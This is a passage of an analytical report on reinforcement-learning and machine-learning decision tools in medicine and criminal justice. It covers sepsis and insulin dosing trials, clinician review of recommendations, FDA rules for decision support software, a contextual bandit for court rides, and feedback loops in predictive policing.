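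A unit with ten such patients and a new recommendation every four hours would reach 1,000 recommendations in about 17 days. Three dangerous doses in that time would be far better than 20, but still too many for a hospital to ignore. About one in 18 of the recommendations doctors stopped would be unsafe, compared with nearly six in ten in the simulation. Stopping the 284 safe recommendations would not always be a mistake, since "safe" meant only that the dose was not extreme, and a doctor may have good reasons to prefer another. But if the policy is better than usual care, some of those patients would lose a benefit.

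Nobody has measured these rates on a ward. Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026) report in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* that no hospital has adopted any of the sepsis treatment recommenders. There are several reasons to expect different rates on a ward.

People miss more of what they rarely see. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months, so that about 1 percent of the cases they read had cancer. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12 percent. If doctors' misses rose in the same proportion when unsafe doses became rare, they would let through eight or nine of the 20 unsafe doses in the example. This is only an illustration,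 because looking for a tumour differs from judging a dose, and the radiologists' setting changed along with the rarity of cancer. The radiologists' false alarms were also somewhat less frequent in normal work, so doctors on a ward might stop fewer safe recommendations.

Automation bias also tends to grow with a system's accuracy. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, participants searching images for target letters became more likely to accept a mock system's false alarms as it became more accurate.

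The errors in the simulation were also unusually easy to recognise. The researchers chose extreme doses so that specialists would agree about them, and doctors in a pilot agreed with 93 percent of the safe and unsafe labels. People have done much worse with subtler errors. In an experiment that Nagendran and colleagues cite, only 10 percent of 50 general practitioners disagreed with wrong advice about a skin problem. Participants in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, accepted half of the incorrect recommendations even though they reported trusting them less.

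The sepsis physicians did much better than the radiologists in the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Rarity of errors cannot explain the difference, since close to a third of the later suggestions in the mammogram experiment were also wrong. The extreme doses probably helped the sepsis physicians, and it may also have helped that each had to choose a dose before seeing the system's. A hospital that shows the recommendation first should not count on a rate of 83 percent.

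The physicians had no time pressure and no other patients waiting, and a researcher was recording their answers. They also knew the system was unproven, and they might question it less after a successful trial. These conditions would tend to make the simulated figures too favourable. On the other hand, the simulation allowed only one decision per patient, whereas a doctor on a real ward can watch how the patient responds and correct a dose within the hour.

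### Disagreeing with a policy that may know better

Festor and colleagues could call a dose unsafe because specialists agreed that it was. But developers hope treatment policies will improve on specialists' decisions, and a policy can do that only if some of its recommendations look wrong to doctors. The researchers call this the "mysterious oracle dilemma". The system's advice may be better on average but occasionally harmful, and the doctor has to tell whether a given recommendation is helpful or harmful.

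Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, put 24 intensive care clinicians in this position. They picked four real patients at moments when the AI Clinician recommended something different from what most doctors had done. They did not mark answers right or wrong because they had no way of knowing which were right. Clinicians who saw the advice chose the recommended direction for both fluid and vasopressor 42 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent among those who did not. Seven clinicians ignored the advice throughout. Twelve "negotiated" with it, for example by accepting the fluid but not the vasopressor, or by trying one first and waiting to see what happened. Three either accepted a recommendation whole or rejected it, and two always followed at least part of it.

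Many of the clinicians judged the advice by how closely it matched guidelines or their own habits. One refused to give vasopressors before fluids because "We never jump straight to vasopressors". Some evidence favours giving vasopressors early, so this disagreement showed only that the advice was unusual. The clinician may have been right about this patient or may have turned down a better treatment.

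Whether review helps in such cases depends on which recommendations the doctor rejects. Suppose that she and the policy disagree about 100 doses. The policy's dose is better in 60 cases and hers in 40, always by the same amount. If she accepts everything, 60 patients gain and 40 lose compared with her own treatment, a net gain of 20. If she rejects everything, the net gain is zero. If she rejects a share *h* of the harmful recommendations and a share *b* of the beneficial ones, it is:

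Net gain = 60 × (1 − b) − 40 × (1 − h)

At the rates from the simulation, with *h* at 0.83 and *b* at 0.29, the net gain is about 36, so her review adds almost as much as the policy achieves alone. If she rejects half of the harmful recommendations and half of the beneficial ones, the net gain is 10, and patients would have done better without her review. With these numbers, review improves on automatic acceptance only if she rejects harmful recommendations at more than 1.5 times the rate of beneficial ones.

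In the simulation, doctors rejected bad recommendations nearly three times as often as good ones, but the bad recommendations were for extreme doses. In the two-dose example, where the better dose looks worse at the bedside, a careful doctor could easily reject good recommendations more often than bad ones. Calculating the ratio for a real policy requires knowing which of the disputed doses were better.

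Developers still have to decide what to do with the overrides. According to *Learning from Disagreement* (2026), researchers studying RL for treatment have tended to treat a clinician's departure from the learned policy as the clinician's error. The paper proposes instead that the system learn from overrides until its recommendations incorporate the judgement behind them. Both approaches assume in advance who is right. A system that learned from doctors who reject unfamiliar doses would stop recommending those doses, including any that would have saved lives.

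### What a doctor at the bedside adds

The strongest evidence in favour of review comes from a much larger experiment with imperfect advice. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, used a model that ranks 12 treatment plans by predicted mortality. Its developers evaluated it as the AI Clinician was evaluated, by weighted importance sampling on old records, although it is not described as RL. The model's estimated performance was better than doctors' across 6,928 patients, but this advantage disappeared for some kinds of complex case.

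The researchers then gave complex cases to 228 American critical care physicians, after five sepsis experts had scored every possible treatment. Physicians who saw a single recommended treatment made optimal decisions, by the experts' scores, 56.3 percent of the time. The figure would have been 31.8 percent if they had always followed the recommendation. Physicians without advice reached 47.1 percent, which was not significantly different from the 56.3 percent reached with it. Physicians' review clearly prevented much of the harm that blind acceptance would have done, but the experiment did not establish that physicians decide better with the advice than without it.

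Physicians who received advice chose the exact recommended plan 26.8 percent of the time, compared with 8.0 percent for physicians without advice. Poor advice influenced their choices about as much as good advice. But when the advice was poor, many chose a neighbouring plan, with slightly more or less of a drug, and these plans were far more often optimal than plans further from the recommendation. A system that only let physicians accept or reject a recommendation would remove this option.

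A doctor can also collect evidence that the system lacks. Eleven of the 24 clinicians in the 2023 study said they would want to examine the patient further, for instance by ultrasound or by raising the patient's legs, which shows whether the heart would respond to more fluid. A rejection based on such a test is much better evidence against a recommendation than a rejection based on habit, so hospitals could ask doctors to record the basis for each rejection.

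Expert scores cannot settle the harder cases, though. A treatment better than anything the five experts would have chosen would have counted as poor, and physicians who moved away from it would have appeared to improve it. A trial that measured survival would avoid this problem, but clinicians want a credible trial before they follow the advice, and such a trial requires clinicians to follow it. Sivaraman and colleagues describe this as a chicken-and-egg problem. If clinicians overrode every unfamiliar dose, patients in both groups would receive much the same treatment, and the trial would reveal little about the doses in dispute.

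## Insulin dosing software: patient trials and the FDA's test

Learned doses are easier to test on patients with diabetes than on patients with sepsis. Nurses can measure blood glucose from a finger prick several times a day, and a poor insulin dose usually shows in the readings within hours, so a doctor can correct the next one. But too much insulin causes low blood glucose (hypoglycaemia), which can make a patient lose consciousness. Researchers in Shanghai have tried two dosing systems, RL-DITR and iNCDSS, on hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. RL-DITR, which uses RL, was tested without a control group. The iNCDSS trial was randomised, but its published report does not show that the system uses RL.

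### A policy trained on a model of the patient

*Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes RL-DITR, a system built from the records of 12,981 patients over 119,941 days of treatment. RL-DITR uses neural networks, which the researchers trained in two stages, whereas the AI Clinician was a table of doses.

They first trained a patient model, which predicts how a patient will respond to an insulin dose. It condenses the patient's history, including earlier glucose readings, diagnoses, symptoms and drugs, into a list of numbers called the state. It then uses this state and a proposed dose to calculate the next state, the next glucose reading and a reward. Each day has seven steps (before and after each meal, and at bedtime), so repeating the calculation seven times forecasts a whole day.

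The researchers then trained the policy on both this model and the records. Training minimised the sum of three equally weighted terms. The first favours recorded doses that were followed by good readings, the second favours doses that do well in the patient model, and the third penalises any difference from the dose the doctor gave. In use, the system builds possible seven-step plans, keeps the ten best at each step and recommends the one with the highest expected total.

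Wang and colleagues say they included the doctors' doses to guarantee safety. The third term makes unusual doses less likely but does not rule them out, just as a penalty failed to remove every hazardous dose from the AI Clinician. The patient model's glucose predictions were also wrong by an average of 2.1 mmol/L on one set of test records and 2.3 on another. If it predicts a safe 6.0, an average error could put the true value at 3.8, which is already low.

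The reward depends only on the glucose reading *b*, in milligrams per decilitre. It is −1 if *b* is below 70. Otherwise the formula is:

reward = 1 − min(15.5, 10 × [1.509 × ((ln b)^1.084 − 5.381)]²) / 7.75

In the units that most hospitals outside the United States use, this gives:

| Glucose (mmol/L) | Reward |
|---|---|
| Below 3.9 | −1 |
| 3.9 | 0 |
| 6.2 | 1 |
| 8.6 | 0.5 |
| 10.0 | 0 |
| 11.1 | −0.5 |
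| Above 12.1 | −1 |

The published article places one bracket differently, which would make every reading of 70 or more also score −1. This is almost certainly a misprint, because the rewards in the study rose and fell with the share of readings in the target range, and they could not have done so if every reading scored the same. The version above is the standard one in diabetes research.

Even the correct formula contains a debatable judgement. It scores a reading of 3.8 the same as one of 2.0, although the first may call for a glass of juice and the second is an emergency. It also scores a reading of 13 the same as one of 30. A doctor could not discover this from a recommendation of 14 units, but an outside reviewer could by working through the formula, and could then ask whether the policy takes too little care to avoid the most severe lows.

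### From expert opinion to sixteen patients

Wang and colleagues tested the policy in stages and let it influence treatment only in the last two:

| Stage | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Records from a hospital that supplied training data | 40 patients, 226 doses | Average difference from an expert panel's dose: 1.18 units for the system, 1.46 for junior doctors, 1.27 for intermediate and 0.95 for senior ones |
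| Records from another hospital | 40 cases | Experts who did not know which plan was which preferred the system's in 64% of comparisons, and in 66% when they repeated the review |
| Bedside use | 40 plans for 20 patients | Doctors adopted 77.5% of plans in a second review, more than in the first |
| Trial | 16 patients for up to five days | Mean glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L |

The first two stages measured whether experts liked the doses. The panel that set the reference doses came from the hospital where several of the developers worked. A dose better than the panel's would have counted as an error. Wang and colleagues interpret the rising adoption at the bedside as growing trust, but doctors may have begun to check less carefully.

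The trial ran in 2022 at Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai. The researchers compared each patient's first 24 hours with the last 24. Mean glucose fell, and the share of time between 3.9 and 10.0 mmol/L rose from 61.4 to 85.5 percent. The share below 3.9 barely changed, at 1.2 and 1.3 percent. No patient had severe hypoglycaemia.

The trial had no control group, so it cannot show how much of this improvement was due to the system. The patients had come into hospital to get their glucose under control. They ate standard meals, staff measured their glucose seven times a day, and someone would have adjusted their insulin anyway. To decide how many patients they needed, the researchers assumed, from earlier studies and the hospital's own patients, that a mean glucose of 11 would fall by 2.5 if clinicians adjusted the insulin without RL-DITR. With RL-DITR, it fell by the same amount, from 11.1 to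 8.6.

The trial shows that the software could read live hospital records, that doctors were willing to use its doses, and that it did not often cause severe harm. With only 16 patients, it provides little evidence about rare harm. Even if a severe event affected 17 percent of patients, there would be about a one in twenty chance that none of the 16 had one. Wang and colleagues call the trial a proof of concept and ask for a large randomised trial.

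### iNCDSS against senior doctors

*Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control in Patients* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of iNCDSS at three Shanghai hospitals, including Zhongshan. The trial assigned 75 patients to doses recommended by the software and 74 to doses chosen by specialists with more than ten years' experience. The main outcome was the share of time over five days that a glucose sensor on the patient's skin read between 3.9 and 10.0 mmol/L.

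This share was 76.4 percent with the software and 73.6 percent under the senior doctors. The estimated difference was 2.7 percentage points in the software's favour, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −2.7 to 8.0. The researchers had decided in advance to call the software "noninferior" if the interval excluded a loss of 6 points or more, or about 86 minutes a day. The lower limit was a loss of 2.7 points, about 39 minutes a day, so the software passed. The interval also included zero, so the trial did not show that the software was better.

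Patients in the software group received a median of 27.2 units of insulin a day, compared with 30.2 in the other group, but this difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for starting doses. Neither group had an episode of severe hypoglycaemia. By the same calculation as for RL-DITR, having no episodes among 75 patients is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4 percent.

The iNCDSS trial provides much stronger evidence than the RL-DITR trial, but it is not evidence about RL. Ying and colleagues describe "machine learning algorithms" and never mention RL. They cite a 2023 proof-of-concept paper for the details of the method, not the RL-DITR paper. Six researchers worked on both systems, so the methods may overlap. But the iNCDSS trial began recruiting in October 2021, almost nine months before the RL-DITR trial started, so it was not a follow-up to that trial. *Clinical Effectiveness,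 Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) also calls iNCDSS "machine learning-driven". Anyone who cites the iNCDSS result in support of RL would first have to establish how the developers trained the system.

Rodrigues and colleagues reviewed seven randomised trials of AI insulin systems and did not find that AI consistently outperforms expert doctors. One of the largest benefits came from a voice assistant that used no learned dosing policy. In a trial with 39 adults, it asked patients at home for their morning glucose and adjusted their insulin by rules that clinicians had approved. Eighty-one percent of its users reached their glucose target, compared with 25 percent under standard care. They also averaged 7.3 dose changes in eight weeks, compared with 1.6 under standard care, so much of the gain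 probably came from adjusting the dose more often.

Wang and colleagues compared RL-DITR, an opaque model, with a traditional set of readable rules. One simple rule subtracts 2 units from the dose if the relevant reading is below 80 mg/dL, leaves the dose unchanged up to 109, and adds 2, 4 or 6 units in steps above that. RL-DITR came closer than the rules to the doses doctors had given, but nobody has reported a trial in which patients did better with RL-DITR than with the rules. Rudin has proposed that sellers of opaque models report how well interpretable methods perform, which would require a comparison between RL-DITR and the rules.

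### Who approved the trials and who could stop a dose

The ethics committee of Zhongshan Hospital approved the RL-DITR trial, and committees at all three hospitals approved the iNCDSS trial. Every participant in both trials gave written consent. An ethics committee decides whether researchers may reasonably ask patients to take part, but it does not normally inspect a reward function or rerun the training.

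In the RL-DITR trial, the doctor in charge confirmed the doses twice a day and could adopt or reject each recommendation on the screen. In the iNCDSS trial, doctors reviewed the next 24 hours' doses on their morning rounds. Doctors adopted 90.2 percent of the recommendations from RL-DITR and 98.9 percent (752 of 760) of those from iNCDSS.

Doctors rejected only eight doses, so the iNCDSS result is close to what the software would have achieved alone and cannot show how well doctors would catch a dangerous dose. They may have agreed because the doses were good, and the absence of severe events supports this. They may also have reviewed the doses only briefly. In the intensive care simulation, by contrast, doctors stopped 29 percent of the safe recommendations, though those patients were sicker and the doctors had just written down doses of their own.

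The treating staff monitored patients day to day with finger-prick tests. Patients also wore continuous sensors, but doctors in both trials did not use the sensor data to guide treatment, and the RL-DITR researchers left the sensors' alarms off. This kept the sensors from influencing the doses, but it also removed a possible warning during the night. Neither published article names an independent board that followed the safety data and could have stopped the trial.

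A randomised trial provides some of the checks of an external review, even when the developers run it. Glucose readings from new patients do not depend on how anyone prepared old records, so faulty time blocks in those records cannot inflate the result. Random assignment also makes it unlikely that hidden differences between patients explain a large effect. The developers still choose the patients, the margin and the control group's doctors. In the iNCDSS trial, the three senior doctors who set the control group's doses were co-authors of the article and knew which group they were treating. An independent statistician produced the random sequence and the sensor recorded the outcome, which limits the bias this could introduce. Rodrigues and colleagues rated only one of the seven trials they reviewed as having a low risk of bias overall.

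### The four conditions in American law

In the EU, an independent notified body assesses many medical software products before sale. In the United States, whether a regulator examines dosing software at all can depend on whether a doctor is able to examine the reasons for each dose. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device, and with it from device regulation by the FDA. The software must meet all four of these conditions:

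1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test equipment, or patterns or signals from systems such as heart monitors.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, either about the patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines.
3. Its purpose is to support health professionals, or give them recommendations, on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
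4. It is meant to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software when she decides about a patient.

The FDA explains how it reads these conditions in guidance that does not bind courts or companies. It revised the 2022 version on 6 January 2026 (Cooley, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, 2026) and replaced that revision on 29 January with the current version, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The law firm McDermott Will & Schulte judged in *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) that the January changes let more products reach the market without FDA review.

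The main change is to the third condition. Previously, exempt software could only offer a list of options, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. The FDA still regards a single specific recommendation as failing the condition, but it now says it will not enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The agency's examples include software that recommends a particular antibiotic.

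### Applying the conditions to an opaque insulin policy

Consider a policy like RL-DITR, which a company wants to sell to American hospitals for routine insulin doses on ordinary wards.

The first condition depends on how the hospital measures glucose. The FDA treats a single laboratory glucose result as medical information, which meets the condition, but treats the stream of readings from a continuous monitor as a pattern, which does not. RL-DITR used seven finger-prick readings a day. Separate readings do not generally count as a pattern, but the FDA acknowledges a continuum between a single sample and continuous sampling, so a company could not be certain that these readings would meet the condition. If the company connected the same policy to a continuous monitor, the software would be a device.

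The second condition is easier to meet, because doctors discuss diagnoses, laboratory results and current drugs when they treat diabetes. An unusual input, such as a genetic variant with no accepted link to insulin needs, would make the condition harder to meet.

An exact dose is a specific treatment output, so the policy would fail the third condition unless the FDA chose not to enforce it. The FDA makes that exception when only one option is appropriate, which is rarely true of insulin doses. If 10 units are appropriate, 11 usually are too. Wang and colleagues counted two doses as in clinical agreement if they changed the insulin in the same direction and differed by no more than 20 percent. The FDA accepts a ranked list as long as the software is not intended to direct the doctor's judgement, so the company could avoid failing the condition by displaying three doses in order of preference,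 though the policy would be just as opaque.

The fourth condition is where opacity should matter most. The FDA recommends that the software or its labelling give, in plain language:

- the intended users and patients
- the inputs the software needs, and how to obtain them
- how the developers built and tested the algorithm, on what data and with what results
- relevant facts about the individual patient, including missing or unexpected data

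The company could supply all of this information for a neural network. The FDA lists machine learning among the general approaches that a maker might summarise, and it applies the same standard to simple and complex software, whether or not the code is secret. A doctor who read the description would know that the developers had trained the policy mainly on Han Chinese patients eating hospital meals. She could judge whether her own patients were similar, but she would still not know why the policy recommended 14 units rather than 10 for a particular patient.

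Whether that is enough depends on what "the basis" of a recommendation means. An opaque policy can qualify if the basis is the general method and the evidence for it. If the basis is instead the reasons for this dose, it is hard for a deep RL policy to qualify, because it selects doses by expected rewards over later steps. The statute's wording favours the stricter reading, since it refers to the basis for "such recommendations" and to decisions about an individual patient. The FDA's list is closer to the looser reading, except for its last item.

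Insulin dosing is relatively well suited to independent review. A doctor can work out a dose from the printed rules, compare it with the system's, and look up yesterday's readings to see how the patient responded. If the system displayed its seven-step glucose forecast, she could check that the next day too. Testing a recommendation against her own reasoning in these ways is closer to independent review than reading a description of the algorithm.

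A sepsis policy like the AI Clinician would do worse than the insulin policy, because the FDA holds that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions cannot meet the fourth condition. The FDA's reason is that the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. JD Supra's *FDA Finalizes Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* reports that the 2022 guidance put the limit on urgent decisions under the third condition. The limit has since moved, but software that recommends a vasopressor dose for a patient in shock is still regulated. Any version of the insulin policy that advises patients directly is also regulated, since the exemption covers only software for professionals.

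A weakness of the law is that the maker, which has an interest in avoiding outside review, makes the initial judgement about whether doctors can review the software themselves. The test depends on the maker's intent, and a maker that believes its software meets the four conditions does not have to ask the FDA first. The test also does not measure what doctors do, so a system whose users accept 98.9 percent of its doses could still qualify if its maker designed it to permit independent review.

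### Authorisation, updates and checks in the hospital

If the software is a device, its maker generally needs the FDA's permission before selling it, unless that type of device is exempt. There is no well-documented case of the FDA authorising a treatment policy learned by RL. The public record is not enough to rule one out, because the agency's list of AI-enabled devices gives each product's name, maker and medical field but not how it was trained. Neither of the Shanghai articles reports an FDA authorisation.

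Authorisation applies to a particular version, which is a problem for software that developers expect to retrain. The trials tested version 1.0 of RL-DITR, and Wang and colleagues had already prepared a way to add information about diet. Since late 2022, American law has allowed the FDA to approve certain future changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. In its December 2024 guidance on such plans for AI, the agency asks for a description of the intended changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. If the FDA approves the plan, the maker can release updates that follow it without submitting a new application.

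For an insulin policy, the plan might allow retraining once a year on new records from the same kind of patient. It could require the new version to recommend hazardous doses no more often than the old one on a fixed set of test cases, and to run for a month before doctors see its output. The plan would not cover a new use, such as dosing children. A change to the reward should also get a new review, even if the intended use stays the same, because the old tests may not measure the outcomes that get worse under the new reward.

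No regulator can check in advance how a policy will behave on every ward. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health and technology organisations, published voluntary guidance on what hospitals can do themselves. They ask hospitals to find out how a vendor tested its tool and looked for bias, check that the tool suits their own patients, monitor it after introduction and report safety problems confidentially.

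RL-DITR's developers excluded patients taking glucocorticoids, which raise blood glucose and are common on general wards. They trained the policy on patients who ate hospital-supplied meals, and 92 percent of those patients were Han Chinese. A hospital considering RL-DITR could check how it performs on its own patients by running it without using its doses in treatment. It could also have a specialist review the recommendations that differ most from the doctors' doses, and test how the policy responds when someone misses a meal.

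Once the software is in use, a single hospital may treat too few patients to notice a problem. Suppose an update doubled the share of patients who have a hypoglycaemic episode from 5 to 10 percent. By the standard calculation, detecting this would take about 430 patients before the update and 430 after it. A ward that treats 40 patients a month with the software would need almost eleven months after the update to detect the change, while ten similar wards that pooled their reports could detect it in five weeks.

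## Reinforcement learning proposals for courts and policing

RL-DITR reached a hospital ward, but a search for similar systems in criminal justice, mainly among research papers, found no deep RL system in use for bail, probation, court support or police patrols. One may exist, since police forces do not always publish what software they buy. The documented court and probation algorithms are fixed risk scores, which do not learn from the decisions they inform. The RL research consists mostly of proposals that have not been tried in practice.

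Most of these proposals concern patrols. Joe, Lau and Pan (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Approach to Solve Dynamic Bi-objective Police Patrol Dispatching and Rescheduling*, used RL to decide which patrol should respond to an incident and how to rearrange schedules afterwards. Pan worked for Singapore's Home Team Science and Technology Agency, a government body, but this does not show that the police adopted the method. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Joint Police Patrol and Dispatch* (2024) treats each patrol car as a separate learner and aims to shorten emergency response times. *Adaptive and AI Driven Vehicle Patrol Scheduling with Integrated Emergency Response* (2025) also combines patrol scheduling with emergency response.

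In *Cooperative Patrol Routing*, Palma-Borda, Guzmán and Belmonte (2025) used Málaga's crime data to plan unpredictable patrol routes for three of the city's districts. The routes covered more than 90 percent of the highest-crime 3 percent of points on the map, and 65 percent of the highest-crime 20 percent. These figures measure where patrols would go, not whether they would reduce crime there.

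Proposals for courts are rarer. *SMaRT* (2026) takes a method for assigning limited resources and applies it to mediation in the Kenyan judiciary. A more detailed proposal for criminal courts uses a contextual bandit to decide which defendants should get a free ride to their hearing.

### A contextual bandit for rides to court

When a defendant misses a hearing, the judge often issues a warrant, which can lead to arrest and weeks or months in jail. Some people miss hearings because they have no way to get to court. In *Learning to Be Fair*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2024) designed a hypothetical transport programme for defendants in Santa Clara County, California, who cannot afford a lawyer and are represented by the public defender's office.

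Offering rides where they produce the most extra appearances per dollar favours people who live near the courthouse. Suppose every client has a 75 percent chance of appearing unaided and would certainly appear with a ride, but some live two miles away and others six. At the researchers' assumed price of $5 a mile in each direction, a ride costs $20 for the nearer clients and $60 for the others. It takes four rides on average to gain one appearance, so each extra appearance costs the office $80 among the nearer clients and $240 among the others.

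In Santa Clara, Vietnamese clients tend to live farther from the courthouse than white clients. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues applied the obvious plan to the office's records and found that, with $50,000 a year, it would spend $6.86 per white client and $4.54 per Vietnamese client. They therefore built a preference for equal spending into the system's goal:

| Element | In the simulated programme |
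|---|---|
| Context | Facts about the client, such as past attendance, the charge and distance from court |
| Actions | A return ride, a public transport voucher or nothing |
| Reward | 1 if the client appears, 0 if not |
| Budget | $5,000 for 1,000 clients |
| Stated preference | Similar spending per person on white and Vietnamese clients |

The bandit needs no Bellman equation, because one client's ride does not change the next client's circumstances. It looks for the policy with the highest utility:

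U = share of clients who appear − λ × Σ | spending per client in the group − spending per client overall |

The sum runs over the groups, and λ sets how heavily unequal spending across groups counts against the policy. If λ is 0.004, a one-dollar gap between a group's spending and the average counts as much as four missed hearings per 1,000 clients.

At first the system does not know how much a ride or a voucher helps, so it has to experiment. Suppose 200 similar clients have received vouchers and 150 of them appeared, while two have received rides and one appeared. The averages are 75 and 50 percent, and a system that always chose the better average might never offer such a client a ride again. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues compared three ways around this:

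- Epsilon-greedy usually takes the action that looks best but occasionally acts at random.
- Upper confidence bound (UCB) compares optimistic estimates. If it starts with no opinion about either rate, these are about 80 percent for vouchers and 91 percent for rides, so it would try another ride.
- Thompson sampling draws a plausible value for each rate at random and takes the higher one. Here it would choose the ride about one time in six.

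This example leaves out cost and group. For each new client, the actual method also solves an optimisation problem that weighs the estimates against the budget and the preference for equal spending.

### Results of the simulated programme

The researchers simulated the programme 2,000 times, each time with 1,000 clients drawn from the office's data, so nobody received a ride. Thompson sampling and UCB gained much more utility during the learning period than assigning transport at random, and ended with better policies. Epsilon-greedy also beat random assignment during learning, but took longer to find a good policy.

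The preference for equal spending narrowed the gap between the groups without closing it. With an overall target of $5 per client, average spending on Vietnamese clients was:

| Method | With the preference | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| UCB | $2.79 | $1.64 |
| Thompson sampling | $3.79 | $2.81 |
| Epsilon-greedy | $3.71 | $2.62 |

The published article gives two values for λ, 0.0006 where it describes the simulation and 0.004 where it reports these spending figures. The penalty on inequality is almost seven times as large at 0.004. An earlier version (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2021) reports the same spending figures from an older and smaller dataset and gives 0.004 in both places, so the published table may be left over from that version. An outside reviewer with the code could find out in minutes which value was used, but a lawyer approving rides one at a time could not notice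 the discrepancy, because either value would produce plausible decisions.

Somebody also has to choose λ. The researchers asked 297 Americans to pick among five ways of dividing a transport budget between Black and white clients when the Black clients lived farther away. Most would accept fewer court appearances in order to spend more on the Black clients. On average they favoured roughly equal spending, but opinions varied widely among both Democrats and Republicans. The survey shows that people can answer such a question, though the respondents were a cross-section of the public, not the clients who would go without a ride.

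A real programme would face problems that the simulation did not include. The office might offer a ride weeks before the hearing, so the system would have to make many more decisions before it received the result. The law may forbid the office to consider race, and the office would then have to use a substitute such as neighbourhood. The researchers also assumed, when calculating the spending gap, that everyone who gets a ride appears in court. An earlier version of the paper cites a trial of free rides to medical appointments as evidence that untargeted rides may not improve attendance.

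The evidence is much better for a cheaper measure, automated text reminders. Goel and co-authors (2023) randomly assigned 5,709 clients of the same office to receive reminders or not. Judges issued warrants for 12.1 percent of clients without reminders and 9.7 percent of those with them, or one fewer for about every 42 people reminded. Reminders also reduced the share of clients jailed for missed hearings from 6.2 to 4.8 percent. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues suggest that discouraging judges from issuing these warrants might reduce jail time more simply and effectively than rides. A bandit algorithm could not identify this option, because it chooses only among the actions its designers list.

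### How patrol records can mislead

The ride programme learns only from the transport it offers. Police software can have a similar problem, with greater consequences. Predictive policing systems forecast where crime will occur so that commanders can send officers there. These systems are not RL, but what the officers find becomes data for the next forecast. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses this feedback using an urn of coloured balls.

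In a simple example, two areas have the same crime rate, but police records show 60 incidents in area A and 40 in area B, perhaps because officers used to patrol A more. The urn therefore starts with 60 red balls and 40 black ones. Each day the commander draws a ball, returns it, and sends the only officer to A if the ball was red or to B if it was black. If the officer discovers an incident, which is equally likely in both areas, the commander adds another ball of that colour.

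After the first new incident, the urn holds 101 balls. The new ball is red with probability 0.6, so the expected share of red balls is:

0.6 × 61/101 + 0.4 × 60/101 = 0.6

The same calculation applies at every later step, so the expected share stays at 60 percent and does not move towards the true 50 percent. In any single run the share drifts and then settles, and in about 95 percent of runs it settles between 50 and 69 percent. The final figure depends on the initial records and chance, not on crime.

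Collecting more data makes the error look more convincing. After several years the records might show 6,000 incidents in A and 4,000 in B, and a commander would take this for strong evidence. The officer would notice nothing wrong, because she finds incidents equally often wherever she goes. An analyst who divided each area's incidents by its number of patrols would see equal rates.

If the true rates differ even slightly, the result is more extreme. With a 10 percent chance of finding an incident in one area and 11 percent in the other, the urn eventually sends the officer only to the second area. If her visits were proportional to crime, she would go there 52 percent of the time.

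Ensign and colleagues also simulated two districts of Oakland, California, using estimates of drug use as a proxy for the true crime rate. Police should have spent 56.7 percent of their time in the first district, but the urn model eventually sent them there all the time. When the researchers simulated PredPol, a commercial system that police in Los Angeles and elsewhere were using, its allocations varied widely between runs and did not settle at the right level.

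These results assume that the police learn of crime only by finding it, but residents also report crimes, including in areas that no officer visited that day. If reports and discoveries count equally, then by Ensign and colleagues' formula the urn would send police to the first Oakland district about 60 percent of the time, much closer to 56.7 percent. In the example with equal crime rates, accurate reports would eventually bring the share back to 50 percent. The danger is therefore greatest for offences that residents seldom report, such as drug possession.

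### The correction and its limits

Ensign and colleagues propose a simple correction. When the officer discovers an incident, the commander draws a second ball and adds the new one only if the second ball's colour differs from the first. With 60 red and 40 black balls, the chances of adding a ball, given that the officer finds an incident, are:

red: 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24

black: 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24

New records now arrive equally from both areas, as they should. The expected share of red balls is 55 percent after 100 new records and 51 percent after 900. The correction discards about half of the discovered incidents. An alternative is to keep them all but give less weight to those from heavily patrolled areas. The importance weights in the sepsis studies are based on the same idea.

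The correction is applied to the software's input data, so a police force could use it without access to the vendor's code. In the simulations, PredPol's corrected forecasts were still noisy but stayed around the right level. Ensign and colleagues did not test the correction with a real police force, and they expect technical difficulties in a city with many areas, where the chance of police visiting any one area is small.

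A more serious limit is that the correction assumes officers discover crime in proportion to how much there is. Suppose crime is equal in both areas, but officers search more people in A, so they find an incident on 15 percent of visits to A and 10 percent of visits to B. The corrected urn would settle at 15/25, or 60 percent, for A, and the original bias would return. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that crime records are noisy and skewed, and that their solution might fail as a result. To find this bias, a reviewer needs evidence from outside the police records, such as a survey of victims.

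The patrol proposals can have the same problem. A policy like the one for Málaga earns its reward by covering places where records show a lot of crime. If a police force retrained it on incidents that the force's own patrols had found, the policy could send officers back to the same streets.

### Learning by trial on defendants

Bail decisions lack three advantages that the insulin trials had: patients gave written consent, staff measured every patient's glucose, and nearly everyone agreed on the goal.

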